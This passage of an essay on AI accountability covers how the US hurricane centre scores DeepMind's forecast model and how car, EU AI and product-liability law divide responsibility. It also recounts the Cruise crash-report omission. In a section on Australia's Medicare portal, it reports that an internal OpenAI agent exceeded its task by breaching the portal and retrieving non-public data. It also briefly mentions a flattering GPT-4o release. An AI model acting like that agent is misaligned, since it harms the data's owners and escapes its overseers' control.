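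Michigan Public (2025) reported that Google's engineers developed the model with scientists from NHC and Colorado State University and introduced it in June 2025. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett explains that NHC and its partners tested AI models before using any for operational decisions. As forecasters gained experience during the 2025 season, they began to use the models as guidance, while the physics-based models kept running. Forecasters can follow DeepMind's prediction, blend it with others or disregard it, and NHC remains responsible for the forecast.

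### How NHC scores a forecast

After each season, NHC's analysts produce a final record of each storm's path and strength, called the "best track". Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, define track error as the distance between the forecast and best-track positions, and intensity error as the absolute difference between the forecast and actual maximum wind speeds. They average the errors separately for each lead time because tomorrow's position is much easier to predict than next week's.

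An average error means little by itself, since some seasons' storms are easier to predict than others. NHC therefore compares track forecasts with a simple baseline, CLIPER5, which uses a storm's current motion and the typical behaviour of past storms but no information about the surrounding weather. Skill is the percentage by which a forecast reduces the baseline's error:

$$s = 100 \times \frac{e_b - e_f}{e_b}$$

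where $e_b$ is the baseline's average error and $e_f$ the forecast's. For three-day Atlantic forecasts in 2025, the baseline missed by an average of 293.5 nautical miles and DeepMind's model by 66.5, so its skill was $100 \times (293.5 - 66.5)/293.5$, or 77%. The official forecast missed by 81.4, a skill of 72%.

All three averages cover the same 103 forecasts. NHC compares models only on identical sets of forecasts, because otherwise a model that was offline during the year's hardest storm to forecast would look better than it was.

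### The results for 2025 and 2026

These are the 2025 average errors at three and five days, in nautical miles for track and knots for wind. The wind baseline is a similar simple model.

| | Forecasts | Baseline | DeepMind | Official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic track, 3 days | 103 | 293.5 | 66.5 | 81.4 |
| Atlantic track, 5 days | 59 | 428.8 | 173.1 | 168.5 |
| Pacific track, 3 days | 87 | 230.9 | 45.3 | 52.6 |
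| Pacific track, 5 days | 49 | 403.7 | 87.3 | 111.9 |
| Atlantic wind, 3 days | 104 | 31.0 | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| Atlantic wind, 5 days | 59 | 37.3 | 21.9 | 20.4 |
| Pacific wind, 3 days | 87 | 19.3 | 12.9 | 10.5 |
| Pacific wind, 5 days | 49 | 24.3 | 16.7 | 14.2 |

DeepMind's model had a smaller track error than the official forecast at most lead times in both oceans. Its wind speed forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones in the Atlantic and less accurate at every lead time in the Pacific. Hogsett says the official forecast surpasses any individual model, which is hard to reconcile with the 2025 track results. Forecasters could often see DeepMind's prediction before they made their own, so the comparison does not fully separate AI from human forecasting.

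NHC's tables give no margins of error, and the number of forecasts makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The Atlantic had 13 named storms in 2025, and the comparison omits the first two because DeepMind's model was not yet available. The 103 three-day forecasts therefore come from at most 11 named storms, and forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm usually have similar errors. Even if DeepMind had beaten the official forecast on eight of 11 storms, a result at least that good would occur by chance about one time in nine if the two were equally accurate. The small gap at five days in the Atlantic is almost no evidence of which forecast is better. The lead at three days is more believable because it also appeared in the Pacific and DeepMind did well again the next year.

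Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports 2026 figures up to 6 September from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief. Across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, DeepMind's track errors were as much as 30% smaller than NHC's at five days. Its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as NHC's, but a method that combines several models and corrects their biases did better than either.

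Those figures include no Atlantic hurricanes. According to WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026), the Atlantic's only hurricane of the year, Isaias, became one on 7 October. The season produced 10 named storms in the Atlantic and 20 in the eastern Pacific, three of which reached Category 5, the highest category. NHC published its 2025 verification at the end of March, so its full results for 2026 will probably appear next spring.

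DeepMind's paper in *Nature*, published in August 2026, tested the model on storms from 2023 and 2024. On average, its three-day forecasts of track, intensity and the extent of strong winds were about as good as other models' two-day forecasts. A test on past data can include more storms, but developers may know how those storms turned out while adjusting the model. NHC's live results are better evidence in this respect, because developers could not adjust the model to fit storms that had not happened yet.

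### Why this evidence is unusually good

Forecasters can check a five-day hurricane forecast after five days, whereas it can take years to learn whether a driverless fleet causes fewer deaths. The accuracy of a storm's predicted track and strength is also close to what matters, since people largely use these predictions to decide whether to leave home. These measures are still proxies, because a storm can follow the predicted track exactly and drown people with unexpected rain.

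NHC scores track and intensity separately, so the scores show when a model is good at one and bad at the other. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has an AI model that predicted tracks very well in 2025 but showed "no skill whatsoever" on intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). Its developers then trained a second model to predict and correct the first one's errors. ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* reports that the corrected forecasts performed about as well as the leading models on 2025 storms kept out of the training data. Lowry cautions that the correction does not yet apply to ECMWF's AI ensembles, the sets of alternative forecasts on which professional forecasters mostly rely.

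NHC also uses its past errors to show forecast uncertainty on its public maps. The cone consists of circles large enough to contain two-thirds of the official track errors from the previous five years. In 2026, the three-day circle for the Atlantic had a radius of 95 nautical miles. A storm's centre should therefore fall outside its circle about a third of the time, and anyone can check how often it does.

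NHC is a public body and does not sell DeepMind's model, but it is not fully independent of it. Its staff helped to develop the model, and Cangialosi and Martinez, who wrote the verification report with two colleagues, also co-wrote the *Nature* paper, as did Franklin. The risk of bias seems small, because NHC's scoring rules are older than the model and other researchers can repeat the calculations from public records. It would still be better if somebody who did not help to develop the model repeated them every year.

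### Storms unlike those in the records

Average accuracy can hide rare failures in hurricane forecasts, as it can in Waymo's crash record. A model would have an average error of 66.5 nautical miles over 100 forecasts if it missed by 60 nautical miles in 98 of them and by 385 in the other two. If those two were the last forecasts before a major hurricane reached a city, the average would not make up for them.

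*AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather, an earlier Chinese AI model, predicted typhoon tracks for 2020–2024 better overall than physics-based models. However, it did worse than they did on storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

A learned model might be especially weak on "gray swans", which Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, define as plausible extreme events that nobody has yet observed. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (*PNAS*, 2025). They trained several versions of the AI model FourCastNet, including one on the full weather record and another on a record without storms of Category 3 or above. They then tested them on Category 5 storms.

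Both versions of the model were about equally accurate on global weather, but the one trained without strong storms could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms. It had not learned from weaker storms how strong a storm could become. A standard accuracy score would not have shown this difference. When the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast them there with some skill, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. A storm that breaks records only for Florida may therefore be less of a problem than one stronger than any in the training data.

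FourCastNet is older than DeepMind's hurricane model, and more recent results are mixed. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026), written mainly by researchers at the insurer AXA and the French research institute INRIA, compared newer AI models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. FGN, a DeepMind model that uses the same method as its hurricane model, gave better probabilities than the ensemble for a storm's location on about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that the researchers could score. The comparison counts storms rather than overlapping forecasts, so the result is very unlikely to be due to chance.

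FGN still tended to underestimate the strongest winds, and its range of predictions did not properly reflect the uncertainty. A related model built for hurricanes may do better on wind, because DeepMind also trained it directly on storm records. Unlike Sun, Chalumeau and colleagues did not remove any strong storms from the training data. Their results make it less likely that AI models are generally poor at forecasting hurricanes, but do not show how well the models would forecast a storm beyond the range of past examples.

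DeepMind now generates 1,000 scenarios for each storm, up from 50 in 2025, partly to capture rare events such as a sudden strengthening. If a model gives an outcome a 1% chance, 50 independent scenarios will include it about 40% of the time, while 1,000 will almost certainly include it, on average ten times. But if training has left the model giving such a storm almost no chance, all 1,000 scenarios may miss it.

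Researchers can look for this problem before a real storm exposes it. DeepMind has released its code and model weights, which should make it easier for an outside group to retrain the model without the strongest storms and repeat Sun's test. Testers could also build on Hakim and Agrawal's work on Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. Hakim and Agrawal made small changes to the starting conditions until the storm turned west towards the US coast in their weather model, as Hurricane Sandy had in 2012. The resulting storm had a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's, which usually means a stronger storm. Testers could run several models from those starting conditions and compare the forecasts. They couldn't check which forecast was right, because the storm never happened, but forecasters could learn from large differences where to be careful.

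### What parallel models and forecasters add

Physics-based models are a useful safeguard because their equations do not depend on data from similar past storms. They also make errors, but Hogsett says these are of a different type from those of AI models. If two models each typically miss by 80 nautical miles and their errors are unrelated, the average of their forecasts will typically miss by about 57. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average will typically miss by about 76, so the second model improves accuracy only slightly.

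The two kinds of model are not fully independent, because both need an accurate estimate of the current atmosphere. A gap in the observations could cause errors in both at once, which would be a common-cause failure. This is one reason to keep sending aircraft into hurricanes. Cangialosi and colleagues believe the extra measurements help explain why NHC's track forecasts are more accurate when US coastal warnings are in effect.

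Human forecasters can judge whether a model's prediction makes sense for a given storm. They have about three hours to prepare each forecast, whereas a driver supervising a Tesla may have seconds to correct an error. From 2023 to 2025, NHC's forecasters detected a larger share of episodes of rapid strengthening than the models in its comparison did, although DeepMind's model was available only in 2025.

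Forecasters also keep the public forecast from changing abruptly. DeepMind's model had much smaller track errors than NHC for Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September 2026, but the model's early predictions shifted erratically. NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency, because officials cannot repeatedly order and cancel an evacuation. This is reasonable, but NHC could measure and publish how much accuracy it loses when forecasters hold back from following a model's new track.

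When models disagree, the forecast most of them share is not always the best one. Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that conventional models first predicted Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start. Isaias came ashore near Destin, in the Panhandle, on 9 October. Nobody could have been sure of that when the forecasts first diverged, so in such cases it is sensible for both areas to prepare until new observations settle the question.

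## Who the law holds responsible

The US National Hurricane Center is responsible for its official forecast, whichever model its forecasters follow. Responsibility for other AI systems is often more divided. One company may train a model, a second adapt it and a third run it for the public. The law may hold a different company responsible before release, during use and after an accident.

### Cars in America and Britain

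American car makers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, which cover things like brakes, lights and crash protection, and can then sell them without NHTSA's approval. This works tolerably for brakes, because a standard can specify how quickly a car must stop, but no federal standard tests whether software can drive. NHTSA's main powers are to demand information, investigate defects and seek recalls once cars are on sale. Makers whose designs do not fully comply with the standards need an exemption, and Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* describes the agency's April 2025 plan to expand its exemption programme. Some states add their own checks, such as California, which requires a permit for driverless cars and can suspend it.

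Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts the main check before release. Each self-driving vehicle needs government authorisation, under safety principles meant to make it at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. That standard is stricter than the human benchmark in Waymo's published comparison, which includes drunk and distracted drivers.

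Each vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which is responsible for how it drives. This will usually be the manufacturer or developer, according to CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. If the car can travel without anyone on board who could take control, a licensed operator must also oversee it. Someone who sits at the wheel while the car drives itself is a "user-in-charge" and generally commits no offence through how it drives. Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK* mentions exceptions, such as using an automated vehicle in a dangerous state. The protection covers only authorised self-driving features, so a driver using assistance like Tesla's would remain responsible. Under a 2018 act, the insurer of a self-driving car pays the victims first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

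The minister can also serve notices on companies that break the rules if road users suffer loss, damage or even "annoyance", CMS explains. This would seem to cover drivers stuck behind a row of stationary taxis in a power cut. Most of this is not yet in force. The government cannot authorise a vehicle until its safety principles take effect, and Carrilho, writing for Net Zero Compare in September 2026, gives 2027 as the target for full implementation.

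### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides duties between a "provider", which develops an AI system or puts its name on it, and a "deployer", which uses the system in its work. The heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems. Before releasing one, the provider must manage its risks, test it, document it and assess whether it conforms to the Act. The provider must then monitor the system in use.

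*Article 26*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk site, sets out the deployer's duties. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep the logs it generates automatically for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using the system.

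None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards were late, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption gives companies a reason to delay a large safety improvement, which could bring the whole system under the Act.

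Cars are mostly outside the Act. European authorities approve new types of vehicle under separate legislation, which is supposed to include matching requirements for AI later.

The Act's high-risk category covers only some AI in critical infrastructure, namely systems used as a "safety component" in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The AI Act Service Desk gives the example of a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the Commission's draft guidelines "a narrow gateway", because a system must meet several conditions at once. The 2026 amendment excludes AI used solely for convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Software that times traffic lights to shorten queues would therefore probably be exempt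 if an independent device stopped two conflicting lights from turning green together, but could be high-risk without that device.

### Compensation for defective software

The new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 rules. It expressly treats software as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it through the cloud. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Compensation can cover medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury.

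A maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the maker released the product. It loses that defence if the defect came from a software update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. This rule suits AI much better than the old assumption that a product does not change after it leaves the factory.

The directive also helps injured people who have less evidence than the company. Once an injured person has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, showing that a defect is likely can be enough, unless the company rebuts it. But the AI Act requires deployers to keep logs for a minimum of only six months, while people normally have three years to sue, so a company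 may have lawfully deleted its records before a court can order it to disclose them.

It remains unclear how the directive will treat a chatbot's advice. Its preamble distinguishes software, which is a product, from information, which is not, so a company could argue that a harmful answer is only information. An injured user's lawyers would reply that the software produced it. OpenAI has already argued in the American suits against it that ChatGPT is not a product.

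| | Before release | During use | After harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| US vehicles | Maker certifies its own vehicles; some states require permits | Maker or operator reports crashes | NHTSA can seek a recall; courts award damages |
| UK self-driving vehicles | Government authorises the vehicle and licenses any operator | Authorised company answers for the driving | Insurer pays, then recovers from those at fault |
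| EU high-risk AI | Provider tests, documents and assesses | Provider monitors; deployer oversees and keeps logs | Provider reports serious incidents |
| EU product liability | No duties | Maker remains liable for its updates | Maker pays without proof of carelessness |

### What Cruise left out

All of these rules depend on evidence that the company usually holds. The clearest example is the crash that ended the driverless taxi service run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM).

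On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise car with nobody inside. The Cruise braked but hit her too, and she ended up underneath it. The engineering firm Exponent, which examined the crash for Cruise, found that the software had misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the car. The car stopped briefly. Then, as its designers had intended after a minor collision, it tried to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Her legs were still in view of a side camera, but the software did not recognise them as a person's.

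The next day, Cruise staff met officials from NHTSA, the California DMV and other agencies. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for Cruise, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. The staff meant to play the full video and rely on it to show what had happened. In some meetings a poor internet connection disrupted the playback, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise's written crash report to NHTSA also left it out.

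Quinn Emanuel blamed poor judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It did not find that staff had intended to mislead officials in the meetings. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and Cruise soon stopped driverless operations across the country. It recalled 950 cars in November to correct the software. In 2024 it agreed to pay $112,500 to California's Public Utilities Commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine. GM, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the taxi service that December. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more than the fines did, and California could suspend them only because it had required them.

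### The American reporting rules since

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) has governed crash reports since 16 June 2025. Manufacturers of driverless and driver-assistance systems, and operators of driverless cars, must report a crash if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it. They have five days to report it if somebody dies or goes to hospital, if a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist, or if an airbag opens. For driverless cars, they also have five days if a vehicle needs towing, and they must report less serious crashes monthly.

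A crash counts even if the car allegedly contributed to it without touching anything, so NHTSA should receive reports of some crashes that Waymo leaves out of its comparison with human drivers. The time allowed for reporting starts when a company learns of an allegation, even from the news. The company must report what it knows and add the rest later. A late, incomplete or untruthful report can bring the same daily fines as an unanswered information request, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

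Under the version that applied to Cruise, the first report of a serious crash was due within one day. A longer deadline may produce fuller first reports, but lack of time was not why Cruise's report was incomplete. The penalty for an untruthful report is more relevant, although NHTSA can impose it only if it finds out what the company omitted, as it did with Cruise because there was a video.

The order still has two gaps. It covers only crashes, so it does not require a company to report a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised NHTSA for no longer requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes whose only reportable feature is that the car needed towing. NHTSA will therefore miss some crashes that badly damage a car without setting off an airbag.

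The public sees less than NHTSA does, because a company can ask the agency to keep the narrative part of a report confidential. Readers would expect to find there that a car had dragged somebody. The order is also temporary. NHTSA issued it on 24 April 2025, according to a Department of Transportation filing, and the reporting duty lasts three years from that date.

### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Canberra time, an internal OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending breached a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

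| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |

*Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports that officials were furious that OpenAI had taken so long. The dates support the complaint, but a reporting deadline alone would have removed less than a third of the delay. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach, which it found in a retrospective review of "billions" of agent runs. It then waited at least 29 days before telling anyone in the agency, and wrote to an inbox meant for tips from the public. The government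 was responsible for the last nine days of the delay.

Data breach laws usually require the organisation that holds the data to notify others of a breach. That does not help if the organisation has not noticed the breach, and Services Australia began investigating only after OpenAI's email. The company whose agent caused the breach was in a much better position to give warning. Australia's government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, which should also require companies to give notice when their agents cause a breach.

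The EU already requires something similar of providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, who must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* distinguishes this duty from the one for high-risk systems. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. If that rule had applied to the Medicare breach, and the five days had started on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report it by 17 August, 24 days before it sent its email.

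If a deadline starts only when a company becomes aware of an incident, the company can avoid it by not looking for incidents. Lawmakers could correct this by also requiring companies to review their agents' actions within a set time, perhaps two weeks.

### State laws on large AI developers

American states have begun to impose reporting duties on the largest AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report such incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026).

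These laws mainly address catastrophic risks. California's definition of a critical incident focuses on deaths, injuries and comparable dangers, so it might not cover a breach like Australia's and probably would not cover a release like the flattering version of GPT-4o.

Illinois's SB 315 also starts in 2027. From 2028, it will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The value of these audits will depend on whether auditors test the safeguards directly. In the EU, auditors of online platforms have often checked mainly that a company had documented a process.

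### An update in a road tunnel

Responsibility is hardest to divide when one company builds on another's model. Suppose a supplier sells software that counts vehicles in video for traffic surveys. In 2028 a company that runs a road tunnel retrains it on footage from its own cameras and connects it to the lane signals, so that a red cross closes a lane when a vehicle breaks down. A year later the supplier updates the software to ignore anything that has been still for ten seconds, so that it doesn't count parked cars twice. The update makes surveys more accurate, but in the tunnel the software loses track of a broken-down van, the red cross goes out, and a driver hits the van and is badly hurt.

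The tunnel company was only a deployer while it used the software to count cars. When it gave the software a new purpose that made it high-risk, the company became the provider under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* and took on the duties to test, document and monitor the whole lane-closing system. The supplier is no longer a provider of that system, but it must hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing. These supplier duties do not apply if the supplier has clearly specified that customers must not turn its software into a high-risk system.

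The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its parts to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. The 2026 amendment made breaches of either duty punishable by fines. The supplier's opt-out appears to apply only to the first duty, so a supplier that knowingly keeps sending updates to the tunnel may still need a written agreement.

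If the supplier's product were a general-purpose model, the tunnel company could also become the provider of the model it modified. Its duties for the model would then cover only its own modification, according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*. It would still be responsible for the whole lane-closing system.

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) offers a practical way to prevent this kind of accident. A supplier's safety case contains a claim about a component, an operator's contains a claim about the system in a particular place, and explicit assumptions connect the two. Here the tunnel company's argument depends on the software continuing to report a vehicle after it stops. If the company had written down that assumption and sent it to the supplier, an engineer might have seen that the update would make it false.

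The update may also count as a "substantial modification", which would require a new conformity assessment. This depends largely on whether the tunnel company planned for such a change in its original assessment. If the update does count, the supplier arguably became the provider by making it, since the Act extends that status to any third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system. A court would have to decide whether an automatic update to a component qualifies.

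After the crash, the provider has to report, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of a serious incident, or within ten if somebody dies, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. However, Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* explains that operators of critical infrastructure with equivalent duties under other rules would report most incidents under those rules instead.

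The injured driver can seek compensation under the Product Liability Directive without knowing which company made the mistake. If both are liable, she can recover the whole amount from either, which protects her if one is bankrupt. The tunnel company would probably be liable as the maker of the lane-closing system. The supplier would be liable if its component was defective, but it could argue that the software worked properly for surveys and that the fault lay in the tunnel company's design.

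The two companies should share the cost according to who could have prevented the crash. If the supplier installed the update overnight without notice, it should pay most of the cost, because the tunnel company had no chance to test the new version. If the supplier described the change three weeks ahead and the tunnel company installed it untested, the tunnel company should pay most, because it could have closed the tunnel for one night, parked a van in front of a camera and seen the red cross go out. The contract should therefore give the tunnel company notice of every change, the right to delay an update and a way to restore the old version.

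### Who should carry the main burden

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that liability should generally fall on whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply. For AI, that party must be able to see and fix the flaw. It also needs enough money or insurance to pay for the harm, or the threat of liability will have little effect.

| | Can it see the flaw? | Can it fix it? | Can it pay? |
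|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Often first, if it monitors use | Yes, in every copy | Usually, if it is large |
| Operator | Yes, in local conditions | It can restrict or stop use | Usually, with insurance |
| User | Only in their own car or conversation | They can only intervene or stop | Rarely |
| Auditor | Only what the client shows or it tests | No | Up to a point |
| Regulator | Across companies, if they report | It can order a fix | With public money |

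The case for placing the main burden on developers is the strongest. If a developer can correct a flaw for €2 million, and 500 operators would each have to spend €20,000 to work around it, correcting the flaw saves €8 million overall. Developers are also the only ones who can change the model's training. However, a developer may not know how its customers use the product, as in the tunnel example, and this weakens the case.

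Operators know the local conditions. They decide how many cars to send into a city, how many staff to put on duty and when to suspend the service, and developers cannot make those decisions for them. Holding operators responsible also discourages them from buying a cheap model and using it for something it was not built for. But an operator that cannot inspect a supplier's model may be unable to find its flaws at a reasonable cost.

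The best argument for holding users responsible is that people take more care when they bear the consequences. A driver who reaches for a phone at 60 mph makes that choice himself, and the Florida jury in the case against Tesla put most of the fault on the driver. The argument works only for risks that users can recognise and control. It is very weak for a passenger asleep in the back of a taxi, or for a teenager whose feed changes a little every day.

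An auditor could assess a product independently, and being liable to injured people might make it test more and trust its client less. But the auditor might instead withhold opinions on anything difficult, as auditors of online platforms already do. Auditors should be liable for careless work, but they are a poor choice to bear the main liability because they cannot fix the product.

Regulators can compare companies and compel them to hand over evidence. They can also act before there is a victim who could sue, which matters for harms that nobody can trace to one product. But they usually see a flaw after the company does, and they cannot test every weekly update. If a regulator's approval also shielded a company from liability, the company would have less reason to keep looking for flaws afterwards.

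Whoever controls the software and its updates should therefore bear the main responsibility. Waymo does this and also runs the cars. Where a different company operates the system, that operator should answer for the conditions in which it uses the system and for any new purpose it adopts. Users should answer only for what they could reasonably have noticed and prevented. Regulators should require companies to keep logs for at least as long as an injured person has to sue, so that the evidence survives.
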